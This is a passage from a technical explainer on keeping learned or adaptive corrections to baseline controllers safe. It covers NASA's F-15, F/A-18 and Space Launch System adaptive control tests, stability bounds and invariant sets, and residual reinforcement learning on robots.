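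The weights also didn't settle. Each measurement required a frequency sweep, in which the pilot moves the stick back and forth faster and faster. No aircraft could keep up with the fastest inputs, but the update law still adjusted the weights to reduce the resulting error. During a second sweep at −1.5, the weights kept changing, and one reached its lower limit. The changes raised the overall gain, which made the aircraft follow the reference model more closely but reduced its tolerance of further increases in gain. Bosworth warns that continued adaptation could eventually have made the structure vibrate. The update law didn't measure the stability margin, so it would have responded only once oscillations began. Sudden manoeuvres to avoid a collision, or strong gusts, might affect the weights in the same way as the sweep.

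The weights could also grow slowly without a failure. A conference version of Larson and colleagues' report describes a simulator session with a healthy aircraft in which four of the yaw weights kept growing throughout each test. These weights stayed small, and disengaging the network caused only a minor disturbance.

### What the F-15's pilots thought

The project also aimed to make a damaged aircraft easier to fly. Test pilots rate this on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Ratings of 1 to 3 are Level 1, meaning satisfactory without improvement, and ratings of 4 to 6 are Level 2. Pilots use a separate scale to rate the tendency towards *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. A rating of 1 on that scale means no unwanted motion.

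In the 2006 flights, two pilots flew in formation and tracked another jet through a 3 g turn. Bomben and colleagues report that the network helped somewhat with the canard failure. In formation, one pilot's oscillation rating improved from 4 to 1, and the other's rating for precise tracking from 4 to 2. But during the 3 g turn, the second pilot found sideways control worse with the network on. The largest multiplier in these flights was −0.5. It affected the aircraft less than the simulation had predicted, which left little to improve.

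The results were worse when the engineers froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and also help with roll. This failure makes a pitch command also roll the aircraft. The network reduced this coupling in some tests but made the aircraft much more prone to oscillate in pitch. In one tracking task, a pilot's oscillation rating for pitch rose from 2 to 5 with the network on. The pilots were quite good at compensating for the coupling themselves, which suggests that reducing it may matter less for a safe recovery than avoiding oscillation.

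The network didn't noticeably harm the handling when there was no failure. However, Bomben and colleagues say the system needed a lot of tuning in the piloted simulator to work across the flight range. They acknowledge that this contradicts the promise of coping with unforeseen failures, since engineers can tune only for failures they have thought of.

The network's value also depended on the baseline. An early version had such high gains that it handled most of the simulated failures alone. Those gains risked exciting vibrations in the airframe, so the engineers lowered them, and the network then had to contribute much more.

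### A variable gain for the Space Launch System

The Space Launch System, or SLS, is the rocket for NASA's Artemis Moon missions. Its baseline is a conventional controller descended from the one on the Saturn rockets. Engineers calculate its gains in advance for each part of the ascent. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) describes the adaptive component that NASA added. This component multiplies the baseline's command in each axis by a number, k_T. When k_T is 1, the rocket flies on the baseline alone.

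NASA wanted this component because a rocket can differ from its mathematical model in ways that engineers discover only in flight. In 1995, a Conestoga rocket flew with a controller based on the wrong frequency for one of its bending vibrations. The controller responded to the vibration by swivelling the nozzles back and forth until the hydraulic fluid ran out, and the rocket went out of control. VanZwieten and colleagues think an adaptive component like theirs might have prevented this loss and two others in the 1990s.

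The version on the Artemis I flight calculates the multiplier as

$$k_T = H(s)\;\mathrm{sat}_{k_{min}}^{k_{max}}\{\,1 + K_e y_e - K_s y_s\,\}$$

The signal y_e raises the gain when the rocket departs from its reference model, for example by responding too slowly. The signal y_s lowers the gain when the steering command oscillates fast, which may come from bending, sloshing fuel or overworked actuators. The constants K_e and K_s set the strength of each effect. The function sat clips the result to the range from k_min to k_max, and the filter H(s) smooths it.

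If the filter is a simple first-order one with cutoff c, and the result is within its limits, the same law becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{c}\,\dot{k}_T = K_e y_e - K_s y_s - (k_T - 1)$$

The last term, leakage, pulls the gain back towards 1, so the rocket gradually returns to the baseline once both signals fade. The SLS designers took the idea of detecting oscillation partly from the X-15, but ruled out the aircraft's method of raising the gain until an oscillation appeared.

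### How the limits relate to stability margins

In the early SLS versions, the multiplier could vary from 0.5 to 2.0, so it could halve or double the controller's gain, a change of about 6 decibels either way. Engineers normally design a rocket's controller to remain stable if its gain rises or falls by that much. If the adaptive component failed and stuck at either limit, a rocket that matched its model should therefore still be stable. The designers chose a multiplier instead of an added correction partly because its limits could be compared directly with this established margin.

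The comparison has two weaknesses. Engineers normally keep the 6 decibels in reserve for errors in their model of the rocket, and a stuck multiplier could use up most of that reserve. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) therefore describes the limits as margin that designers allocate to the adaptive component. The classical margin also applies only to a constant gain, and a gain that keeps changing can destabilise a system that would be stable at every fixed value in the range.

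The engineers addressed the second weakness with the *circle criterion*, a test that gives conditions under which a system stays stable however the gain varies within a given range. The test is conservative, so failing it doesn't prove that a system is unstable. VanZwieten and colleagues recommend repeating it as the rocket's design changes and considering narrower limits if the margin is too small.

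### "Do no harm"

The designers' main rule was to make the rocket more robust but "do no harm". The adaptive component had to do very little while the baseline performed well, and it could not add unacceptable risk to a normal flight.

This made the adaptive component hard to test. NASA normally checks a rocket's controller by simulating thousands of flights with small variations. For the SLS, each simulation varied about 450 properties of the rocket and its environment, such as thrust, winds and fuel slosh. But the baseline could handle all these variations, so the adaptive component hardly did anything. Even when the engineers doubled most of the variations, it had only a minor effect on performance. These results support the claim that it does no harm in expected conditions, but they give very little evidence that it would work in an emergency.

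The team therefore wrote 48 "stressing cases", many of them well outside the design range, and compared flights with and without adaptation. In one case, the controller and the rocket's structure drove each other into a continuous vibration. Without adaptation, the actuators that swivel the engines worked past the point at which the engineers expected them to fail. Adaptation lowered the gain and kept the actuators below that point.

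The engineers also changed the baseline's gain in simulation until the rocket became unstable. Adaptation increased the tolerable change by an average of 5 decibels, or a factor of about 1.8. During planned test movements, which reduced the component's sensitivity, the increase could be as small as 2.8 decibels. Adaptation also reduced the phase margin by about 5 degrees, against a guideline of 30 degrees.

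The mathematical proofs covered only part of the algorithm. VanZwieten and colleagues report a stability proof for the gain-raising and leakage terms, but it applies only to a modified version of the original design and doesn't account for the limits. NASA later adopted the recommended changes. The team knew of no way to prove stability for the part that lowers the gain, so it used an approximate method based on how the system responds to oscillations.

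### From an F/A-18 to Artemis I

In 2013, NASA tested the Space Launch System (SLS) control software on an F/A-18 jet, whose control system made it respond as slowly as a huge rocket. The jet flew 95 rocket-like trajectories, with and without simulated faults. In other tests, engineers made one of the jet's structural vibrations unstable, and the adaptive component suppressed it. These flights are the best physical evidence that the adaptive component can help in an emergency, though they used a jet in place of the rocket.

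The SLS first flew on 16 November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission, with the adaptive component active until the main engines shut down. VanZwieten and colleagues report that the multiplier generally stayed within 10% of 1. It moved further from 1 in yaw between about 110 and 130 seconds after launch, when the two solid boosters were burning out and lost thrust at slightly different rates. The engineers had expected the component to respond to this, and the multiplier stayed well within the range from their simulations.

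The multiplier also moved more than expected in roll while the core stage flew alone. Later analysis suggested that friction in the engines' swivel bearings was the cause, and simulations that included this friction showed similar activity. The component was responding to a small error in the model, as its designers intended. But the baseline performed well on this flight, so Artemis I mainly confirmed that the adaptive component does no harm in normal conditions.

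### When the pilot adapts too

NASA also used a modified F/A-18 to find out how complex an adaptive controller needs to be. In *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues compared a conventional baseline with three adaptive additions. The simplest had effectively one adjustable parameter each for pitch and roll. The intermediate version used the same parameters but added terms to the update law to prevent excessive adaptation. The most complex also had an extra parameter in each axis to cancel outside disturbances.

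The team relied heavily on its choice of flight conditions for safety. It flew at a speed where no unexpected combination of surface movements could overload the structure, and at 25,000 feet, high enough to recover from a loss of control.

All three additions helped when the engineers simulated a loss of damping, the natural resistance to rotation. Pilots gave better ratings for moving quickly onto a target, although the benefit for holding a precise aim was less clear. Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, found that when a fault made sideways stick movements also pitch the aircraft, the most complex controller's ratings for precise tracking matched those for a healthy aircraft. With a frozen stabilator, however, the controllers reduced some tracking errors but did not consistently improve the pilots' ratings.

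The most complex controller made the healthy aircraft handle worse. One pilot gave it a 5 for moving onto a target, compared with satisfactory ratings for the baseline. He reported repeated overshoots and had to ease off the controls to let the motion die out. Hanson and colleagues traced the problem to the extra pitch parameter, which kept changing how the aircraft responded to his stick while he was trying to learn that response.

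The intermediate controller caused a more dangerous oscillation. The aircraft had lost its roll damping, and the controller had adjusted a parameter to the right value to compensate. The pilot was flying close behind another jet, and swirling air from that jet's wingtip caused a steady roll error. The update law multiplied this error by the roll rate, so as the pilot rolled one way, the parameter moved towards zero and the compensation disappeared. About two seconds later, another roll moved the parameter to the correct size but the opposite sign, which doubled the effect of the failure and set off a severe oscillation.

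A simple cap on the parameter's size would not have prevented this, because any cap that allowed the correct value would also have allowed the wrong one. Hanson and colleagues recommend filtering out steady errors before they reach the update law. The published rating comes from the pilot's second attempt at the task, in which he may have flown less aggressively.

### Much simpler than modern learned policies

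These adaptive components were far simpler than modern learned policies. The F-15 network had seven weights in pitch, the F/A-18 controllers had two to four effective parameters in total, and the SLS component adjusts one gain per axis using a hand-written formula. A modern robot policy is typically a neural network with many thousands or millions of parameters and may take camera images as input.

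The evidence for the floating limiter should apply fairly well to larger networks. The limiter acts only on the command, and the hardover tests assumed that the network had failed completely, so the network's internal complexity made no difference. The evidence about subtler problems is harder to apply to larger networks. Bosworth could plot individual weights to see why the F-15's gain was rising, and Hanson and colleagues could trace a severe oscillation to one number, but engineers usually can't do this with a large network.

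The SLS team deliberately avoided such systems. VanZwieten and colleagues argue that a "black box" with many adaptive gains and little connection to classical stability margins would be hard to justify on a crewed rocket, even if it outperformed the existing controller. When Schaefer and colleagues reported their flights in 2011, the US Federal Aviation Administration had not certified any adaptive controller for commercial use, even a much simpler one.

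## When does a bounded correction keep the whole system safe?

The F-15 engineers needed thousands of simulated seconds to show that their limiter kept the aircraft's loads acceptable. For a simple enough system, a few lines of algebra are enough to check whether a limit keeps the system safe. The algebra also shows how the possible harm depends on the baseline's margin, which is how much disturbance the baseline can remove beyond what it needs for its own work.

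### The baseline's margin

Suppose a single number x measures how far a system is from where it should be, and a controller issues a command u once per time step. Without a command, the error grows by 20% per step:

$$x_{\text{next}} = 1.2x + u$$

The baseline is u = −0.7x, which leaves 0.5x, so the error halves at each step. A learned component then adds a correction c:

$$x_{\text{next}} = 0.5x + c, \qquad |c| \le 0.1$$

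The worst the component can do here is to push outward by the full 0.1 every time. Starting from zero, the error goes to 0.1, then 0.15, then 0.175, and approaches 0.2 without ever passing it. At 0.2, the baseline removes 0.1 per step, which is exactly what the correction adds. If the baseline leaves a factor λ below 1, and the cap is ε, the error after k steps satisfies

$$|x_k| \le \lambda^k |x_0| + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\lambda}$$

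The first term is what remains of the starting error, and it shrinks toward zero. The second is the long-run limit, here 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

A weaker baseline, u = −0.25x, multiplies the error by 0.95 at each step, so it removes only 5% of it. The same correction can then push the error to 0.1/0.05 = 2, ten times as far as with the stronger baseline. With u = −0.2x the factor is 1, so a constant push of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the error at every step, without limit.

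### When the baseline runs out of power

Real motors and control surfaces have limits, so suppose the stronger baseline's command can't exceed 1 in either direction. Once the error x passes about 1.43, the command is held at that limit, and the next error is 1.2x − 1. At x = 5, the system's own growth adds 1 and the baseline removes 1, so the error stays at 5. The baseline recovers from any smaller error, but a larger one grows without bound.

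If the correction is added after this limit, the worst correction reduces the baseline's pull from 1 to 0.9, and the break-even point falls from 5 to 4.5. At x = 4.6, the baseline alone reduces the error to 4.52 and then 4.42, but with the worst correction the error rises to 4.62, then 4.64, and keeps growing. An operating region verified for the baseline alone can therefore be too large for the combined system.

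It matters whether the software applies the limit before or after adding the correction. Suppose it adds the correction first. At x = 4.6, the baseline command is −3.22 and the correction changes it to −3.12, but the limit reduces either value to −1. The correction therefore has no effect there, and the recoverable region stays at 5.

A larger correction can remove the region altogether, even if the baseline has more authority than the learned component. The baseline's spare authority is greatest at an error of 1.43, where it uses about 0.29 to counter the system's own growth and has 0.71 left. A correction of 0.8, added after the limit, exceeds that and can drive the system away even from a start at zero error.

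Larger systems rarely allow such a simple calculation. *Local stabilization of an unstable parabolic equation via saturated controls* (2019) studies processes like the spread of heat, under controls of limited strength. It notes that the recoverable region is much harder to estimate when there are disturbances, because the region's size and the largest tolerable disturbance affect each other.

### Input-to-state stability

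Control theorists have a general version of the scalar result. A system is *input-to-state stable* if its error eventually falls to a level that depends only on the size of the outside input, and that level is zero when the input is zero. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, writes it as a bound with two parts. With the learned correction c as the input, it becomes

$$|x(t)| \le \beta(|x(0)|,\, t) + \gamma\big(\sup |c|\big)$$

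The function β gives the remaining part of the starting error, which shrinks to zero over time. The function γ converts the largest correction into the largest lasting error. In the scalar example without a limit on the command, β is 0.5^k|x₀| and γ doubles its input.

For a linear system, every stable baseline has this property. As Dashkovskiy (2025), in *Introduction to input-to-state stability*, points out, this is not true in general. Sontag gives the example

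$$\dot{x} = -\arctan x + c$$

With no input, x returns to zero from any starting point. But the restoring pull never exceeds π/2 (about 1.57), so a constant input of 2 sends x to infinity.

A more realistic example is a robot arm that can both rotate and extend. A standard controller brings it to any fixed target. But some moving targets that stay within fixed limits cause what Sontag calls "nonlinear resonance", in which the arm's motion grows without limit. In the equations, a moving target acts like an added force, so a learned correction to the force could have the same effect while staying within its cap. Testing the baseline on fixed targets would not reveal this.

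To prove input-to-state stability, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function* V, an energy-like measure that is zero at the target and grows with distance from it. It has to satisfy

$$\dot{V} \le -\alpha(|x|) + \gamma(|c|)$$

where α is the rate at which the baseline removes energy and γ is the most that the correction can add. (This γ need not be the same function as the one above.) Sontag and Wang proved that a system is input-to-state stable if and only if such a function exists. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find it, which for a complicated machine can be the hardest part of the work.

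### Invariant sets

Input-to-state stability limits the size of the error, but a safety requirement usually takes the form of a region that the system must not leave. The matching idea is a *robust positively invariant set*. Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, define it by

$$F(S) \subseteq S \subseteq X$$

X is the set of permitted states, and F(S) contains every state the system can reach in one step from S under any allowed disturbance. If the system starts in S, it stays in S, and every state in S is permitted.

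In the scalar example, the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is such a set, because the largest possible next error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. If the requirement is |x| ≤ 0.15, no such set exists, because the correction can push the error past 0.15 even from zero. If the requirement is |x| ≤ 1, the whole permitted interval works, because the next error is at most 0.6.

Engineers usually want the largest such set, because it contains every starting state from which the system stays safe. To find it, they start with all the permitted states, remove each one from which some disturbance could lead outside the set, and repeat with the remaining states until nothing changes. In the example with limited power and the requirement |x| ≤ 6, the first pass lowers the bound to 5.75, the second lowers it to 5.54, and later passes approach 4.5.

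Wang and Axehill work out the procedure for linear systems whose coefficients can also vary within a known set, and prove conditions under which it finishes in a finite number of passes. They also prove when the procedure returns an empty set for a stable system. An empty set means the cap is too large to meet the requirement from any starting point, which is useful to know before training.

### Bounds that vary with the state

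A fixed cap has to be safe in the worst state, so it is often tighter than necessary in other states. In the first scalar example, the baseline reduces the error by 0.5 in one step from x = 1. Even with an opposing correction of 0.4, the error would still fall to 0.9.

Kim and colleagues use this idea on a robot arm with six joints. Their baseline plans the joint torques a short way ahead and also estimates outside forces so that it can cancel them. The baseline's own planning cost serves as the Lyapunov function V, and from one step to the next it satisfies

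$$V_{\text{next}} - V \le -c_x\|x\|^2 + \gamma_0\|d\|$$

Here x combines the errors in the joints' angles and speeds, and d is whatever disturbance remains after all compensation. The constant c_x measures how strongly the baseline pulls the error down, and γ₀ measures how much a disturbance can raise the cost. The designers choose a target radius r, reserve enough of the pull to handle a small leftover disturbance, and grant the rest to the learned component:

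$$\rho(x) = \frac{c_x}{\gamma_0}\left(\|x\|^2 - r^2\right)$$

Inside the radius, the bound is zero and the baseline acts alone.

The bound was nearly useless in this form. With the estimated constants (9.65 and 2.02) and r = 0.05, it allows a correction of about 0.04 newton-metres at an error of 0.1, while the disturbances that needed correcting reached the order of newton-metres. Kim and colleagues therefore multiplied the bound by 3.5 and capped it at 3 newton-metres. By their formula, this increases the guaranteed radius from 0.05 to about 0.79.

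Even this larger radius depends on a leftover disturbance of at most 0.012 newton-metres, far below the observed disturbances. If the baseline leaves 1 newton-metre uncancelled, the same inequality gives a radius of about 0.46 for the baseline alone and 0.92 with the worst permitted correction. The fairest description of the guarantee is probably that a failed learner could double the error limit in those conditions.

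The proof has two weaker points. When the learned component uses all of the original bound in the worst direction, the two terms in the inequality can cancel exactly. The inequality then shows that the cost can't rise, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the error shrinks to the radius r. The relaxed bound does force the cost down outside its larger radius. The constants are also 10th and 90th percentiles of values from simulation rather than true worst cases, so about a tenth of the measurements for each constant were worse than the value in the proof.

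The experiments are more encouraging. In simulation, Kim and colleagues replaced the learned policy with an adversarial one that always pushed as hard as it could in the direction of the disturbance. The error stayed within the predicted envelope when the bound was in place, but grew far beyond the baseline's when it was removed. This is only one kind of attack, though, and Sontag's arm example suggests that well-timed rhythmic pushes could be worse than always pushing with the disturbance.

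With the normal policy on the real arm, the average error fell from 25.7 to 18.5 mm on a circular path and from 27.8 to 23.1 mm on a figure of eight. When the engineers shook the arm's base, which they had not done in training, the error fell from 16.1 to 10.0 mm. The bound also helped training. Without it, performance collapsed at one point and took tens of iterations to recover.

### Projecting a network's weights

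The bounds described so far limit the learned component's output while the system runs. Designers can instead restrict which networks the training process may produce. Parameter projection in adaptive control keeps a few parameters within known limits, but nobody can write down the set of safe weights for a large neural network. Cao and colleagues estimate a small part of that set at each training step.

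Their main condition is that the combined controller must keep a share of the baseline's pull:

$$V(x_{\text{next}}) - V(x) \le -(1-\gamma)\,\alpha(\|x\|)$$

For the baseline alone, the right-hand side would be −α(‖x‖), where x is measured from the resting point. γ is therefore the fraction of this margin that the network may use up. In the scalar example, with V = |x|, setting γ to 0.8 allows corrections of up to 0.4|x|, and the error still shrinks by at least 10% per step. The command and the next state must also stay within their permitted ranges.

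Each training step works as follows:

1. The learning algorithm proposes a change to the weights.
2. The safety check simulates the system with the proposed weights and records how close it comes to breaking each condition. It keeps similar records for recent weights.
3. From these records, and an assumption about how sharply safety can change between nearby weights, it builds a cautious estimate of which changes are safe.
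4. It replaces the proposed change with the nearest one in that estimated set.
5. It simulates the result. If a condition fails, it makes the estimate more cautious and tries again.

Training starts from the baseline itself, so if every accepted change preserves safety, every controller during training is safe.

Cao and colleagues first tried this on a curve-fitting problem in which the target curve exceeded a safety limit of 1.4. The network followed the curve where it was safe and flattened out at the limit. A version that only penalised violations still exceeded the limit in places. They then trained a controller for a simple moving mass to imitate a deliberately harmful expert. The trained controller became more like the expert but could still stabilise the mass from the states the baseline could handle, whereas the expert failed from many of them.

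The guarantee is only as good as the simulated runs. In the curve-fitting problem, the algorithm checked 64 points along a line, which is fairly dense. The six-joint arm's state has twelve numbers, so an equally fine grid would have about 5 × 10²¹ points. Cao and colleagues instead use selected safety-critical scenarios and acknowledge that these stand in for exhaustive verification. A network could pass every scenario and still be unsafe in states that the scenarios don't cover.

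Exact projection is possible for simpler properties. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) concerns networks whose output is the solution of an equation, which could have several solutions or none. After each update, the method shrinks the weights until the absolute values in each row of a matrix add up to less than 1. This ensures that every controller during training has exactly one output for each measurement, although that output may still be bad.

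*LMI-Net* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, 2026) projects a network's output instead of its weights. The network outputs a proposed controller or stability certificate, and a final layer moves it to a point that satisfies the required matrix inequalities. In tests on linear systems with disturbances, this method met the requirements much more often than penalties did when conditions differed from training. It works because engineers know how to express stability as matrix inequalities for linear systems. Doing so is much harder for a robot that touches objects.

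### Policies that choose at random

When a policy picks at random from a list of separate options, there may be no way to change its choice only slightly. The designer can instead limit how often the adjusted policy departs from the baseline.

Imagine running both policies side by side, with their random choices matched as closely as possible. If their probabilities differ by at most ε at every step, they make the same choice with probability at least 1 − ε for as long as they have agreed so far. They therefore agree for a whole run of H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H, and the chance that the runs differ somewhere is at most

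$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^H$$

For ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000, this is 63%. To keep it below 1% over the same run, ε would have to be about 0.00001.

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) states the result in terms of *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. If the baseline fails in 1% of runs, the adjusted policy could fail in up to 64%. The true figure may be far lower because many departures from the baseline are harmless, but a designer who knows only ε can't guarantee a lower failure rate.

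A system that recovers from its departures does better. *MINT* (2026) considers two runs that separate with probability at most d per step and, once separate, come back together with probability at least ρ. The long-run share of time that they spend apart is then at most about

$$\frac{d}{\rho + d}$$

With d = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, that is about 1%, however long the run is. The chance of coming back together plays the same role as the baseline's pull in the scalar example. The 1% figure is an average, so it offers little protection if a single wrong step can wreck the machine.

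Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and per-token limits on probability ratios also compound, because the ratios multiply. In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can move far from where it started even if every step stays within its limit. Their training method sets tighter limits on early tokens, which influence everything after them, and also limits the average departure so far. Like other methods that limit each update, theirs measures departures from a recent version of the model, not from a fixed baseline.

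The probability calculation is of little use for continuous commands such as torques. Two controllers will almost never output exactly the same torque, so the chance of a difference is close to 100% from the first step, even if the difference is tiny. The stability calculation is the right one for these commands, and it requires a cap that holds in every state, not just a small average error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that an imitator can closely match a stable expert on the states the expert visits but still accumulate errors that grow exponentially with the length of the run, because it drifts into other states where nothing limits its mistakes.

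### What every such proof assumes

All of these guarantees depend on the model of the system. If the error in the first example grows by 30% per step instead of 20%, the strong baseline multiplies it by 0.6 at each step before the learned correction is added, and the long-run limit rises only from 0.2 to 0.25. With the weak baseline the factor is 1.05, so the error grows without limit even if the learned component does nothing. A large margin protects against both a poor model and a poor learner, but the more of it model error uses up, the less is left for the learner's corrections.

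Proving that errors stay bounded may require strong assumptions. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2019) proves that an adaptive controller keeps an aircraft's errors bounded despite hard limits on how far and how fast its controls can move. The proof assumes that the aircraft is linear, with a known structure and known limits on the size of every unknown. It also assumes that each control may lose some, but not all, of its effectiveness, so it may not cover a completely frozen control surface like the one in NASA's F-15 tests.

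Safety depends just as much on the sensors. If the sensor in the scalar example reads 0.5 too high, the baseline steers towards the wrong place, and the error can settle at −0.9 with the correction still inside its cap. If the baseline instead acts on a reading that is one step old, the loop starts to oscillate, and corrections of 0.1 that reverse in time with the oscillation can push the error to about 0.59. With a bound like that of Kim and colleagues, a sensor that exaggerates the error also gives the learned component more authority.

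Someone also has to show that the real system starts and stays inside the operating region. Kim and colleagues assume that a suitable region exists, because computing one for a six-joint arm is intractable. They present their guarantee as conditional on that assumption.

Finally, the written requirement may omit something that matters, such as cost. In *Amortized Feedback Planning*, Huh (2026) caps how far a learned policy can move a simulated thruster's command from the baseline's, but notes that the cap "bounds displacement, not cost". Huh therefore measured cost separately in fresh simulated runs and found that the corrections reduced it by about 2.5 to 3.2%.

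## How much can a robot gain from a bounded learned correction?

Huh's thruster corrections saved only about 3%, but the baseline already came within about 4% of the planner it was compared with, so there was little left to save. A robot that handles objects can gain much more. If its hand closes a centimetre to one side of a ball, the robot fails completely, and a one-centimetre correction may be enough for it to succeed.

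Robotics researchers usually train such corrections with *residual reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to increase that reward. In the residual version, it adjusts only the correction.

### How the training works

Two papers from December 2018 introduced the method. Silver, Allen and colleagues' *Residual Policy Learning* is the source of the basic sum. It was meant to improve imperfect controllers, including those that gradient-based training can't adjust directly, according to Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher's *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* (2023). Johannink and colleagues' *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* added a learned correction to a conventional hand-written controller but, according to *Policy Decorator*, did not control how the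 robot explored.

A typical recent version works as follows:

1. Engineers train a baseline to imitate human demonstrations, then freeze it so that later training can't change it.
2. They add a small network for the correction. Its last layer often starts at zero, as in the driving system *VITAL* (2026).
3. At each step, the network receives the state, such as camera images and joint positions, and often the action that the baseline proposes.
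4. The software limits the network's output to the bound ε and adds it to the baseline's action.
5. At the end of an attempt, the robot receives a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed.
6. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the eventual reward from the state and the total action. The training algorithm then changes the correction in whichever direction raises the prediction.

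The critic learns by comparing its prediction at one step with its prediction at the next:

$$Q(s, a) \approx r + \gamma\, Q(s',\; a'_{\text{base}} + a'_{\text{corr}})$$

Q is the predicted reward, r is the reward at this step, and s′ is the next state. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so earlier successes count more. The critic evaluates the total action because that is what the robot executes.

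Designers disagree about step 3. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the correction both the state and the baseline's action, but in *Policy Decorator*'s tests the state alone usually worked better.

Training a correction is easier than retraining the baseline, which may have billions of parameters and plan many movements at once. In Ankile and colleagues' work, the baseline outputs plans of 870 numbers for a robot with 29 joints, while the correction adjusts only the current step and so outputs only 29. Training a correction is also easier than training a small network to do the whole task. When *Dejavu* (2025) replaced the correction with a small network that ignored the baseline's action, the success rate fell. In *DreamVLA* (2026), a humanoid robot that learned corrections succeeded more often than one that learned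 whole commands with the same amount of training.

### Gains on real robots

Ankile and colleagues trained corrections on a wheeled humanoid with two five-fingered hands. Its baseline had learned to pick up objects and put them in a container from about 1,000 demonstrations with four objects. The baseline succeeded 14% of the time with the hardest object, a small woolly ball, and mostly hovered or missed the grasp. After 134 practice attempts, or about 15 minutes of robot movement, the success rate was 64%. On a harder task, in which one hand passes a package to the other, success rose from 23% to 64% after 343 attempts and about 76 minutes.

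The evaluators ran both policies from the same starting positions without knowing which was which until afterwards. The training times leave out much of the work, since a person had to reset the scene after each attempt and mark it as a success or failure.

Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, added a learned correction to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They first trained the VLA on 200 human demonstrations. With the correction, a robot arm reached 100% success at picking up a cube and at inserting a peg within two hours of training. A comparison method that didn't build on the VLA's actions did too, so these two tasks don't show that the correction was necessary. In simulation, on more varied tasks, the correction learned much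 faster than the alternatives.

A correction can sometimes be learned without practice on a real robot. *VLaRL* (2026) describes training a correction to a frozen VLA entirely in simulation and then transferring it to the real robot.

None of these baselines is verified. They are neural networks that imitate people. On the woolly ball, the bound kept the robot close to a policy that failed six times out of seven. For safety, Ankile and colleagues relied on separate software that used force sensors in the wrists and checked for collisions between parts of the robot. But the baseline did improve how the robot moved. Policies trained without it became faster and more aggressive, and the team considered them unsuitable for a real robot.

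### How wide should the bound be?

A wider bound may let the correction fix more of the baseline's errors, but it also leaves more room for new ones. Yang and Das (2026) tested this trade-off in simulation in *Residual RL-MPC for Robust Microrobotic Cell Pushing Under Time-Varying Flow*. A magnetic microrobot pushes a living cell along a curve while the surrounding fluid changes speed and direction. The baseline uses model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead with a mathematical model. The learned correction can change the robot's velocity by up to a set fraction of its top speed. A run fails if the cell strays more than 10 pixels from the curve.

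Yang and Das trained one policy for each of three limits and tested each policy in 20 runs:

| Limit on the correction | Runs completed | Average share of the course covered | Average error in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of top speed | 10% | 30% | 0.95 pixels |
| 15% of top speed | 100% (implied by the share covered) | 100% | 0.74 pixels |
| 30% of top speed | 85% | 92% | 0.70 pixels |

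The speeds help to explain the result. The fluid can flow at up to 10.8 pixels per second, but a 5% limit allows a correction of only 2.5, which is too weak to counter a strong current that the baseline has failed to handle. A 15% limit allows 7.5. A 30% limit allows 15, enough to overcome the current entirely but also enough to overshoot, which is how Yang and Das explain the extra failures. (In their equation, the limit applies separately to each of two directions, so a diagonal correction can be about 41% larger than these figures.)

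The evidence that 5% is too narrow is strong, because the robot completed only 2 runs out of 20. The evidence that 30% is too wide is much weaker. Three failures in 20 runs, against none, could easily be chance, and another round of training might have produced a better policy with the same limit. The policy with the widest limit also followed the curve most closely in the runs it completed.

The width of the bound also affects training, because the robot explores by trying random corrections. One of *Policy Decorator*'s tasks is to insert a peg with 3 mm of clearance. If random corrections are large, the robot almost never succeeds, so the reward is almost always zero and gives the network little to learn from. Without the exploration controls, the corrections improved one type of baseline on three tasks out of six and did poorly with another type. When the corrections were bounded and introduced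 gradually, the robot reached nearly perfect success on every task if it received exact measurements instead of images.

The exact width of the bound mattered less. Final success rates were similar for bounds from 0.03 to 0.1 when stacking cubes and from 0.1 to 0.5 when pushing a chair, although training was faster with some bounds than with others. A bound below the useful range could lower the final success rate, while one above it slowed learning. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026), training usually collapsed if the correction pushed the robot far from the situations in its demonstrations.

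Two experiments suggest that exploration causes much of this trade-off. *From Imitation to Refinement* (2024) reports that, in an assembly task, multiplying the correction by factors from 0.01 to 0.2 gave similar success rates when the initial random exploration stayed the same size. *Robust Online Residual Refinement via Koopman-Guided Dynamics Modeling* (2025) reports that, when only the amount of exploration changed, too much caused early failures and too little prevented the robot from finding better actions. Designers may therefore be able to keep exploration small during training and choose the bound on other grounds, such as safety.

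A scale factor alone doesn't bound the correction, and in the assembly experiment the network's raw outputs varied greatly in size with the factor.

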